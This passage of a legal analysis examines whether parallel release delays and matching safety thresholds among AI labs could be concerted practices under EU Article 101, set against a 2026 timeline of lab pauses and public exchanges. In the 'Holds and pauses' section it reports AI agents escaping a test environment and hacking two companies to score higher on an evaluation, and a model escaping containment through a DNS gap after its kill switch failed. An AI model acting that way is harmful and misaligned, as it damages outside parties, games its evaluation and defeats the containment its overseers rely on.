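# Parallel release delays and matching safety thresholds among AI labs under EU competition law

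## The question and the European rule it turns on

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) is the EU's main rule against collusion between companies. It covers secret cartels as well as looser coordination in which rivals have promised each other nothing. The rule matters to the companies that build the most capable AI models (the "labs", such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) because some of their safety measures limit what they sell and when. A lab may delay or limit the launch of a finished model for safety reasons (a "release hold"). It may also publish a "safety threshold", a level of dangerous capability at which it will add safeguards, delay release or stop.

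Suppose one lab finishes a model, finds in testing that it is too good at breaking into computer systems, and postpones the launch by a month. Four days later, a second lab with a similar model ready also announces a delay. The two labs have signed nothing and, as far as anyone can tell, have not spoken. The second lab's lawyer has to advise whether its delay is safe under EU competition law.

The provisional answer is that AI labs can breach Article 101 without an agreement, but that copying a rival is not in itself a breach. The article also covers concerted practices, in which firms knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition. *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a European Union note to the OECD, restates that firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do or are likely to do, provided each decides alone. Most of the difficulty lies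 in how the second lab learned what the first would do, and what passed between them before it acted.

No EU authority or court appears to have ruled on conduct of this kind by AI labs. Applying Article 101 to them therefore means arguing from precedents about wood pulp producers, fruit importers and mobile phone operators.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down and asked for an American antitrust waiver so that labs could coordinate on safety (Constantin, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that his company would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Within days, a lawsuit over the labs' alleged agreement followed in the United States (Euronews, *For once, Big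 Tech agreed on something*, 2026). That case concerns American law and will not settle the European question.

### What Article 101 prohibits

Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between undertakings, decisions by associations of undertakings, and concerted practices if they may affect trade between member states and their object or effect is to prevent, restrict or distort competition in the EU's internal market. Article 101(2) makes prohibited agreements and decisions void. It does not mention concerted practices, presumably because they leave no contract to void. Article 101(3) provides an exemption from the prohibition.

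The rule binds "undertakings", the treaty's word for any entity engaged in economic activity. Legal status and source of funding make no difference, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), known as the Horizontal Guidelines. A non-profit parent or a charter that commits a lab to the public good therefore does not exempt it. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, a study of how EU law treats cooperation between AI companies, add that a non-profit's work counts as economic if private firms provide the same thing or could.

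A company and a subsidiary over which it has decisive influence form a single undertaking, so Google and Google DeepMind may plan a delay together. Google and OpenAI may not, because they are separate undertakings. A lab can be a competitor even if it has no rival product on sale. The European Commission also counts potential competitors, meaning firms likely to enter the market within a short period, which its related exemption regulations cap at three years. The Commission requires realistic grounds for expecting entry, and a theoretical possibility is not enough. A lab with a comparable model in late training would probably qualify as a potential competitor.

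An agreement is one of the three forms of collusion named in Article 101, and it requires only a concurrence of wills, not a signature. Hua and Belfield note that EU law has treated gentlemen's agreements, "protocols" and simple understandings as agreements, and that an agreement counts even if the parties never carry it out. By that standard, two executives who end a call with "we'll wait if you wait" have probably made an agreement.

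A decision of an association comes from a body through which firms of the same general type coordinate their market conduct. An example would be an AI industry group's decision to fix a standard waiting period before every launch. Hua and Belfield also expect EU law to treat a body such as the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include large technology companies, as an undertaking in its own right.

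A concerted practice is coordination that falls short of an agreement. An authority does not have to decide which of the two occurred because, according to the European Union's note, it is enough to prove at least a concerted practice. A lab under investigation therefore does not fully answer the charge by denying that it made an agreement.

Article 101(1) lists examples of prohibited conduct. The relevant one here is point (b), which covers practices that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A coordinated release hold keeps a finished product from customers, so it limits production or markets in a fairly ordinary sense. A coordinated pause in training would fall under technical development, and a joint ceiling on spending for computing power would fall under investment. This wording weakens the argument that Article 101 is about prices and has nothing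 to do with the pace of research. But the list only illustrates the general test, so conduct that resembles point (b) breaks the rule only if it also restricts competition by object or by effect.

A restriction by object is conduct so harmful by its nature that no one has to prove its effects on the market. A restriction by effect is unlawful only if an authority or claimant shows actual or likely harm to competition. Even then, Article 101(3) exempts a restriction that brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place.

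### Who enforces it, and what a breach costs

The prohibition and the exemption both apply without any prior decision, under Article 1 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003), the statute that governs enforcement. (It still refers to Article 101 by its old number, 81.) The labs therefore have to assess their own conduct and bear the risk that an authority or a judge later disagrees. Constantin contrasts this with the waiver Amodei wants in the United States, writing that Europe "has nobody to ask".

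Three kinds of body may disagree with them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, investigates possible infringements. Member states' competition authorities can also apply Article 101, order an infringement to stop and impose fines under their national law, but they must give up the case once the Commission opens its own proceedings. National courts apply the article in private lawsuits and may not contradict a Commission decision on the same conduct.

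The Commission can act on its own initiative or on a complaint from a member state or any person or company with a legitimate interest. *欧洲人士质疑美企提议放缓AI研发是“出于私利”* (2026), a report from Brussels by China's state news agency Xinhua, quotes the French lab Mistral accusing some industry leaders of using the moment to consolidate their position and push for rules that hold down competitors. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, said the self-interest was plain to see. Neither remark is an Article 101 complaint, and both are mostly about rules that would slow everyone. A smaller rival loses little, and may gain, when the market leaders hold back their models, so the more natural complainant against a release hold is a customer who had to wait.

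It is unclear which way the Commission leans, and officials' public remarks are not binding. From its title alone, Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* appears to report a view of competition as part of the remedy for AI risk, which would make a joint slowdown harder to defend. Law360 also reports that a senior American official was more open, saying enforcers need to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem.

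If the Commission investigates, it can demand documents, enter company premises, copy records and question staff on the spot. It can also search directors' homes if it reasonably suspects a serious violation and a judge authorises the search. If a lab says it delayed a model on its own judgement, its managers' messages about the delay would be the most important evidence for either side.

The European Commission may fine an undertaking up to 10% of its total turnover in the preceding business year for an intentional or negligent infringement. According to the Commission's page on fines, this means the consolidated worldwide turnover of the whole corporate group, so the ceiling for Google DeepMind would depend on all of its parent's revenue, including advertising. For an association whose infringement relates to its members' activities, the ceiling is 10% of the combined turnover of the members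 active on the affected market. If the association cannot pay, the Commission may collect from its members, but not from those that did not carry out the association's infringing decision and either did not know about it or actively distanced themselves from it before the investigation began.

Ten per cent is the cap on the fine. To calculate the amount, the Commission takes a percentage of the company's annual sales of the product concerned, based on how serious the infringement is (up to 30%, and at least 15% for a cartel), and multiplies it by the infringement's duration, counted in days. In cartel cases it then adds a one-time "entry fee" of 15% to 25% of a year's sales.

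Because of the entry fee, even a short infringement can lead to a large fine. Suppose the Commission treated a coordinated hold of 14 days as a cartel, and one of the labs had €1 billion of relevant annual sales. At the lowest rates, the part of the fine that depends on duration would be 15% of €1 billion times 14/365, or just under €6 million, while the entry fee would be €150 million. It is very uncertain whether the Commission would class a safety delay as a cartel at all. If it did, the leniency programme would also be available, and each lab would have a reason to report the other because the first participant to hand over sufficient evidence can receive full immunity.

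The limitation period gives labs limited protection. The Commission has five years from the day the infringement ends to impose a fine, and an investigation restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time in court.

Companies may also face private claims for damages, which Hua and Belfield warn can far exceed the fine. They cite Merricks v Mastercard, a British claim that sought £14 billion on behalf of 46 million consumers after a Commission decision that had imposed no fine. Claimants against AI labs would have to put a value on receiving a better model a few weeks late, a difficulty that buyers of an overpriced product do not face. If the Commission had already found an infringement, however, they would not have to prove it again.

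### Why the rule reaches American labs

Article 101 can apply even though most of the leading labs have their headquarters in the United States and any contact between them would probably take place there. The leading authority is Intel (case C-413/14 P), the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2017). The Commission had accused Intel, an American chipmaker, of using rebates and payments to shut out its rival AMD. Some of the payments were for computer makers to delay, cancel or restrict products containing AMD processors. Intel objected that the Commission had no jurisdiction over its dealings with Lenovo, a Chinese company, because they concerned chips for delivery in China.

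The Court rejected the objection. It accepted two separate grounds for jurisdiction, and either is enough:

- Implementation. The rule applies if the parties put their arrangement into operation inside the EU, wherever they made it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, companies could escape simply by meeting abroad.
- Qualified effects. The rule also applies if it is foreseeable that the conduct will have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. Probable effects satisfy the foreseeability requirement, and a court looks at the conduct as a whole, so that a company cannot split one strategy into pieces too small to matter.

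Intel was a case under Article 102, the companion rule against abuse of a dominant position, but the Court drew on its Article 101 case law and discussed the two provisions together. Part of the evidence comes close to the labs' situation, since it concerned the postponed worldwide launch of certain computer models. The manufacturer had planned to sell them in its Europe, Middle East and Africa region, and the Court agreed that this was enough to find at least potential effects in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Intel's suggestion that all the machines might have been meant for other parts of the region was speculation.

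A lab that planned to offer a model to European customers but holds it back worldwide is in much the same position. The effects test suits such a case better than the implementation test, because a company that withholds a product does nothing visible in Europe, and it is debatable whether an omission can be "implemented" there. The labs would have a better argument if they had never planned a European launch, or had planned one only for much later. Even then, the Commission would look at the rest of their conduct, and the delay of one model might be part of a wider arrangement that did involve Europe.

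The other threshold in Article 101(1), an effect on trade between member states, should be easy to meet where a lab sells the same model across the whole Union.

### The order of the questions

For the two labs in the example, then, the outcome depends on four questions, which a lawyer would take in this order:

1. Was there concertation? The second lab may have reacted alone to a public announcement, or the two may have had some contact that replaced independent decisions.
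2. Can anyone prove it? Direct evidence may be missing, and parallel delays prove coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation for them.
3. Did the coordination restrict competition, by object or by effect? Coordination between rivals is not automatically a restriction.
4. Can safety justify the restriction?

Under the Council of the European Union's regulation, the authority or claimant must prove the infringement, which covers the first three questions, but a lab that relies on the exemption must prove that it meets every condition. A lab that decided alone would therefore much rather win on the first question than have to prove that its customers were better off waiting.

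## What the labs have done and said

The two labs in the example are invented, but most of what they did resembles publicly documented actions by real labs from 2024 to 2026. These labs have published similar safety thresholds, tied some of their safeguards to what rivals do, held back models or paused training, and responded publicly to one another's proposals. The most important details for the legal questions are whether a lab gave its own reason or cited a rival, and whether the labs were in contact at the time.

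### Similar thresholds

Anthropic published its first framework on 19 September 2023, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

Days later, at an AI summit in Seoul, all three companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary text that the British and South Korean governments announced with sixteen companies. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

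The Seoul text left each company to choose its own thresholds, but the results came out close to one another. For biological weapons, the 2025 versions of the three frameworks drew the first serious line as follows:

- Anthropic: the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and to use them.
- OpenAI: the model gives "novice" actors meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021.
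- Google DeepMind: the model significantly assists an actor with few resources, and so substantially increases that actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event.

Each lab's threshold depends on how much the model adds to a non-expert's abilities. The thresholds differ in the weapons they cover and the baseline they use, and only OpenAI specifies a baseline year. The consequences of reaching the threshold also differ. OpenAI, for instance, required safeguards before deployment for models at this level ("High"), and also during development for models at the next level ("Critical").

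The thresholds have continued to change since then. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for developing novel biological and chemical weapons, and another for automating AI research. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's Amodei proposed that the law require outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

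### Clauses that depend on rivals

The 2025 versions of all three frameworks made some allowance for what competitors do. OpenAI could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment, and it would have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, reasoning that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

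Under these clauses, a lab may do less on safety if a rival does less. A lab can also promise to do more if its rivals do, and Anthropic moved toward such a promise in 2026.

Anthropic's earlier policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. PC Gamer attributed the change to the futility of stopping while everyone else continues. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

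Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, still opens with recommendations for the whole industry and still has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". When version 3.0 came out, Time magazine reported that Anthropic had promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

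On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic also said in mid-2026 that it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did. This is not an unconditional promise, but rivals can learn from it what would change Anthropic's behaviour.

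A similar condition appears in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company published figures on how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. It said it would expect these figures to shift "if there were coordination on pacing the frontier".

### Holds and pauses

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software, some of which had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. It limited access to the model instead of releasing it generally, and gave the model's abilities as the reason.

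OpenAI took a comparable step four months later. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI was pausing and slowing work on its upcoming model Astra because it could not "rule out" critical cyber capabilities. As with Mythos, the concern was that the model might be too good at breaking into computers, but OpenAI cited its own test results and its own threshold. Astra was on sale by 11 September.

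By August OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 21 July it had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios reported that Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also shifting resources towards safety.

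The next pause followed another escape. On 20 September an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The kill switch also failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, for a stated reason that was highly specific to the company. By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training was running without live internet access. OpenAI's earlier *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new containment.

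Anthropic's measures of 30 November are different, because no incident preceded them. Amodei announced three:

- Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own capabilities research.

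*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. He mentions rivals only to show what Anthropic gives up by delaying, writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the steps "voluntary and unilateral".

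The same essay shows that Anthropic hopes others will follow. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and market pressure leads the rest to copy it. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterward.

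Of these steps, only the handling of Mythos Preview, the slowing of Astra and Anthropic's pause in general release are release holds or close to it. The others interrupt training or internal use, so they would affect customers later, if at all. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) led with the training delay, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with the release pause, which makes the delay and the pause easy to confuse.

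### Public proposals and replies

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the American government to back an international framework that could slow AI development, and said that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". The petition did not commit the companies themselves, but Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials.

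Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that Altman had talked at a recent staff meeting about possibly coordinating a voluntary safety pause with other labs, though agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI had meanwhile stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power that the company wanted to save capacity for existing customers. An outsider could easily have mistaken this for another safety measure.

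The next day, Amodei published his first essay on slowing down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for acting now: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He asked every frontier company to act as if that incident had happened to it.

The essay's plan has three steps, and Amodei separates what Anthropic will do alone from what needs others:

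1. Embedded evaluators. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally.
2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries set common safety standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress". This step, he writes, requires coordination across the industry.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach arrangements with authoritarian ones.

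Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to Constantin, he wanted the US government either to mediate the safety talks or to permit them through a narrow antitrust waiver. In a passage relevant to competition law, he also wrote in the essay that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

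Replies came within hours. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman wrote. He called the evaluators a great idea and added that pacing had been a primary topic inside OpenAI in recent weeks. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right". Trent (2026) says in a critical blog post, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also agreed, but does not quote him.

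Altman matched the commitment on evaluators and endorsed slower progress in general, but did not name a date, a model or an amount of delay. The commitment on evaluators is still relevant to pace, because a lab that will slow down only if others verifiably do needs a way to check, and Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace.

The clearest evidence of private contact came over the next few days. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). A day later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Counting back from 15 September puts the probable start of that work in August, before Amodei's essay and perhaps around the time of OpenAI's first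 announced pause. Much less is known about what the labs told one another. The consumer lawsuit filed on 18 September relies on public statements and press reports, and includes no internal documents or minutes.

Both companies continued to call for common rules. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (21 September) called for common measurements and incident reporting to support "better collective action". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic published a roadmap on 19 October that included plans for a policy framework on the pace of development, due by 15 January 2027.

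In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's perplexity record going back to GPT-3.5. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and Pachocki proposed it as a basis for limits across the industry (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*, 2026). Each lab would adopt "common limits" and commit not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Pachocki wrote that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

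On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a broader appeal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes evolving limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. Labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a call for the labs to agree. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They added, "This is a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

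Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own curve for pretraining loss (the same measure in another form) and said he was "responding in kind". He was eager to collaborate on shared measures but doubted this one because it ignores reinforcement learning and so misses much of what makes a model capable. He also thought labs could game it easily, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. He described Pachocki's plan as one that labs could adopt "individually", a more cautious word than "agree".

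### The record in order

In the last column, "none reported" means that no contact about that step has been reported. It does not rule out the wider talks that Lehane confirmed.

| Event | Date (2026) | Stated reason | Known contact between the labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits access to Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Its own: the model's ability to exploit software flaws | None reported |
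| Employees sign "Pacing the Frontier" | July | Competitive pressure stops any lab from slowing alone | Staff of several labs signed; OpenAI helped with the wording |
| OpenAI slows Astra | 7 August | Its own: possible critical cyber capability | None reported |
| OpenAI announces a pause in some training | 18 August | Its own: the Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results | None reported; wider talks may have begun by then |
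| Amodei proposes slowing down | 12 September | Faster AI progress, and OpenAI's incident | OpenAI was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Altman and Musk reply; Hassabis reportedly agrees | From 12 September | Agreement with Amodei | As above; none reported for Musk |
| Altman says OpenAI will not wait for an exemption; Lehane confirms joint work | 14–15 September | None recorded | Several weeks of work between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
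| OpenAI pauses its most capable models' training and evaluation | 20 September–1 October | Its own: a model escaped containment | None reported |
| Pachocki publishes OpenAI's perplexity figures | November | A shared measure for safety standards | Public disclosure |
| Anthropic delays training, pauses general release and adds a 14-day wait | 30 November | Its own: higher standards of security, alignment and misuse prevention | None reported |
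| OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence | 30 November | Keeping people in control | Public appeal to other labs |
| Kaplan publishes Anthropic's loss curve | 4 December | A reply to OpenAI's disclosure | Public exchange and an offer to collaborate |

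## What makes conduct a concerted practice

No published document shows two labs agreeing to delay a model, so a European case against them would probably rest on the looser category of concerted practice. The definition dates from 1972, when the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on an appeal by the British chemical company ICI against a fine over dye prices (*ICI v Commission*, usually called *Dyestuffs*). The Commission argued that it was enough that the dye producers had told each other beforehand what they meant to do, so that each could act knowing that the others would do the same, whether or not they had drawn up a common plan. ICI answered that the Commission had mistaken the ordinary behaviour of a market with few sellers for collusion.

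The formula about knowingly substituting practical cooperation for the risks of competition comes from paragraph 64 of the judgment, which the University of Wrocław's *Antitrust Cases* excerpts. For a lab that holds back a model, the main risk of competition is that a rival launches in the meantime and takes its customers. That risk disappears if the lab knows that the rival will wait too. The test under the Court's formula is whether the labs knowingly removed the risk by cooperating.

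In *Cassella Farbwerke v Commission*, a companion judgment of the same day, the Court said that a producer may change its prices and take account of what its competitors do or foreseeably will do. It may not cooperate with them to settle a coordinated price change and ensure its success by removing beforehand all uncertainty about the essentials, such as amount, subject-matter, date and place. For a release hold, the equivalents would be the length of the delay, the model, the starting date and the countries affected.

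### Deciding independently

The Court developed this idea in *Suiker Unie* (1975). According to *EEC Antitrust* (Verbit, 1977), the Commission had charged 22 organisations that controlled 90% of the Community's sugar production. It alleged that, in countries short of sugar, they sold their surplus only to local producers, or to other buyers only at higher prices or with the local producers' permission. The companies argued, among other things, that regulation had left no room for competition.

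The judgment is now best known for paragraphs 173 and 174, which set out the requirement of independence. The European Court of Justice restated this requirement in *T-Mobile v NMa* (2009). Each company must decide for itself what policy to follow on the market. It may adapt intelligently to its competitors. However, it may not have direct or indirect contact with them that influences their market conduct or discloses its own decisions or intentions, if the object or effect of that contact is to create abnormal conditions of competition. What is normal depends on the product, the size and number of the firms, and the volume of the market. According to the European Union's note to the OECD, some uncertainty remains in a normal market, at least about the timing, extent and details of competitors' future changes.

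A lab may plan around a guess that its rival will hold back a model, but it may not ask the rival whether it will. The prohibition on such contact between competitors covers disclosing a lab's own plans as well as influencing a rival's conduct, so a lab can break it by revealing its plans to a rival even if it asks for nothing in return.

### The three elements and the presumption

A concerted practice has three elements: the firms concert with one another, they then act on the market, and the concertation causes that conduct. Causation would be very hard to prove if an authority had to show what was in a manager's mind. The European Court of Justice dealt with this problem in two appeals that it decided on the same day in July 1999, *Huels v Commission* (1999) and *Commission of the European Communities v Anic Partecipazioni SpA* (1999).

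Both cases concerned makers of polypropylene, a plastic. Between 1977 and 1983 the producers met in secret, twice a month from 1981, to set target prices and share out the market. Hüls, which had a market share of around 5%, said its attendance had led to no conduct on the market. It said it had issued price instructions in line with the meetings only three times and had never passed them on to customers. Anic, which was smaller still, said it had set its prices independently, and that they had moved with everyone else's because the cost of the raw material had changed and four large producers dominated the market.

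The Court rejected both arguments. It presumes that firms which concert with rivals and stay active on the market take account of what they have learned when deciding how to act. The presumption is stronger if they concert regularly over a long period. A firm can rebut it but has to provide the evidence itself. Hüls would have had to prove that the concertation had no influence whatsoever on its conduct. Anic showed at most that it had not carried out the price targets.

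A lab can therefore take part in a concerted practice without copying a rival's delay. If it learns privately that the rival will launch nothing before March, it might use that knowledge to bring its own launch forward, keep its prices up, or give its engineers a few more weeks. The presumption would cover each of these uses. The condition that a firm stays active is also easy to meet, since a lab that holds back one model normally goes on selling its others.

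Hüls also claimed that it had attended the meetings with mental reservations, and had even misled the other producers. The Court rejected this argument. Once the Commission had shown that Hüls went to meetings of a "manifestly anti-competitive nature", Hüls had to show that it had told its competitors it was there "in a spirit that was different from theirs". This requirement is the origin of public distancing, which means making clear to the other participants that one rejects a collusive proposal or does not want the information offered. The word "public" is a little misleading, because it is those participants who must hear the objection. Hüls pleaded that, as a small producer, it could not risk staying away. The lower court had answered that Hüls could have reported the meetings to the Commission.

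### One meeting can be enough

The polypropylene producers met for years, but under *T-Mobile* a single conversation between labs could be enough contact for a concerted practice. On 13 June 2001 representatives of the five Dutch mobile network operators met and discussed, among other things, cutting the standard commission they paid dealers for signing up subscribers. The cut was to take effect around 1 September. Confidential information came up at the meeting, and the Dutch competition authority later fined all five operators.

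The Court held that the presumption can apply after a single meeting. The operators had argued that it should apply only to firms that meet regularly, because it was irrational to suppose that a company would base its conduct on a single meeting, especially one with a legitimate purpose. The Court reasoned that a complex cartel may need regular meetings over a long period, but firms that want to coordinate a single change in one aspect of competition may need only one. The test is whether the meeting gave them the opportunity to take account of each other's information and to replace the risks of competition with cooperation.

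Vodafone, one of the operators, also argued that the discussion could not have had the object of restricting competition, because market conditions would have forced the commissions down anyway. The Court answered that Vodafone was free to adapt to the market, but that an exchange capable of removing uncertainty about the timing, extent and details of the change was still anti-competitive by object. A lab might well argue that it would have delayed its model anyway, but by the same reasoning, that would not necessarily protect it if it had first discussed the date with a rival.

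Like the Dutch commission cut, a release hold is a one-off change to one thing, so a single call could be enough to coordinate it. But the five Dutch operators were the whole market, and no sixth network could enter because the government had issued no more licences. In AI, other developers can still launch while two labs wait. A private call between the two would therefore remove less of the uncertainty than the Dutch meeting did, though perhaps still too much to be lawful.

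### Two kinds of awareness

Under these judgments, awareness alone does not prove collusion. A company may use what it knows about its rivals' conduct on the market, because its right to adapt intelligently to that conduct depends on such knowledge. But if it knows that someone has proposed collusion to it and its rivals, it breaks the law by going along with the proposal, even without saying anything.

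The Court separated the two in *Eturas* (C-74/14), a Lithuanian case from 2016. The judgment, which EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* reproduces, concerned an online booking system that many travel agencies licensed from Eturas. Their contracts did not allow Eturas to change the agencies' prices. Each agency had a mailbox in the system and had to open a message to read it.

On 25 August 2009 the director of Eturas emailed at least one agency under the heading "Vote", asking whether to reduce the online discount from 4% to between 1% and 3%. Two days later, at 12.20 pm, the administrator sent at least two of the agencies a message through the system, announcing that Eturas would cap online discounts at 3% from 2 pm. The administrator wrote that the decision followed an appraisal of the agencies' "statements, proposals and wishes" and that the cap would help to "normalise the conditions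 of competition". Eturas then altered the software so that agencies had to take extra technical steps to give a larger discount.

The Lithuanian competition authority found that Eturas and 30 agencies had taken part in a concerted practice that lasted until March 2010. It reasoned that any agency that used the system and did not object could assume the others would also keep to the cap. Several agencies answered that they had never received or read the message, and some had made no sales through the system.

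The Lithuanian court asked whether it could presume that the agencies knew of the message. The Court of Justice held that, under the presumption of innocence, a court cannot infer merely from the sending of the message that the agencies ought to have known its content. National rules of proof determine whether the sending counts as evidence that they knew. The sending may support a presumption of knowledge when combined with other objective and consistent signs. The agencies must then have a realistic chance to rebut that presumption, for instance by proving that they did not receive the message, did not look at that part of the system, or looked only some time later.

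An agency that knew of the message and did not object could be taken to have tacitly assented to the cap, and so to have concerted with the others who knew. The authority would still need to prove the other two elements, conduct and a causal link, although the presumption from *Anic* and *Hüls* helps to establish the link. If an agency did not know of the message, the cap in the software was not enough by itself to show assent, and the authority needed other objective and consistent evidence.

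An agency that knew had three ways out:

- Distancing. Normally this means telling the competitors. But the agencies had no means of knowing who else had received the message, so a clear and express objection to the administrator could be enough.
- Reporting the practice to the authorities.
- Other evidence, such as proof that the agency had systematically given discounts above the cap. This would rebut the presumed causal link.

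The third way to rebut the presumption is more generous than *Hüls* might suggest. The Court explained that distancing and reporting are not the only ways to rebut it in a case like *Eturas*, which did not concern an anti-competitive meeting. The conduct also differs in degree, since Hüls and Anic argued that they had not fully followed the cartel's prices, whereas an agency that always exceeded the cap would have done the opposite of what the message proposed.

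The European Commission warns that each case depends on its facts and that its Horizontal Guidelines cannot be used as a checklist. How these judgments apply to AI labs is even less certain, but three cases show where difficulties would probably arise.

### A hold copied from the news

In the first case, a lab reads in the press that its rival has postponed a model, and four days later postpones its own. Keeping a finished product from customers is conduct on the market, and the lab may have waited only because its rival did. But the law requires a link between concertation and conduct, and here there is no concertation.

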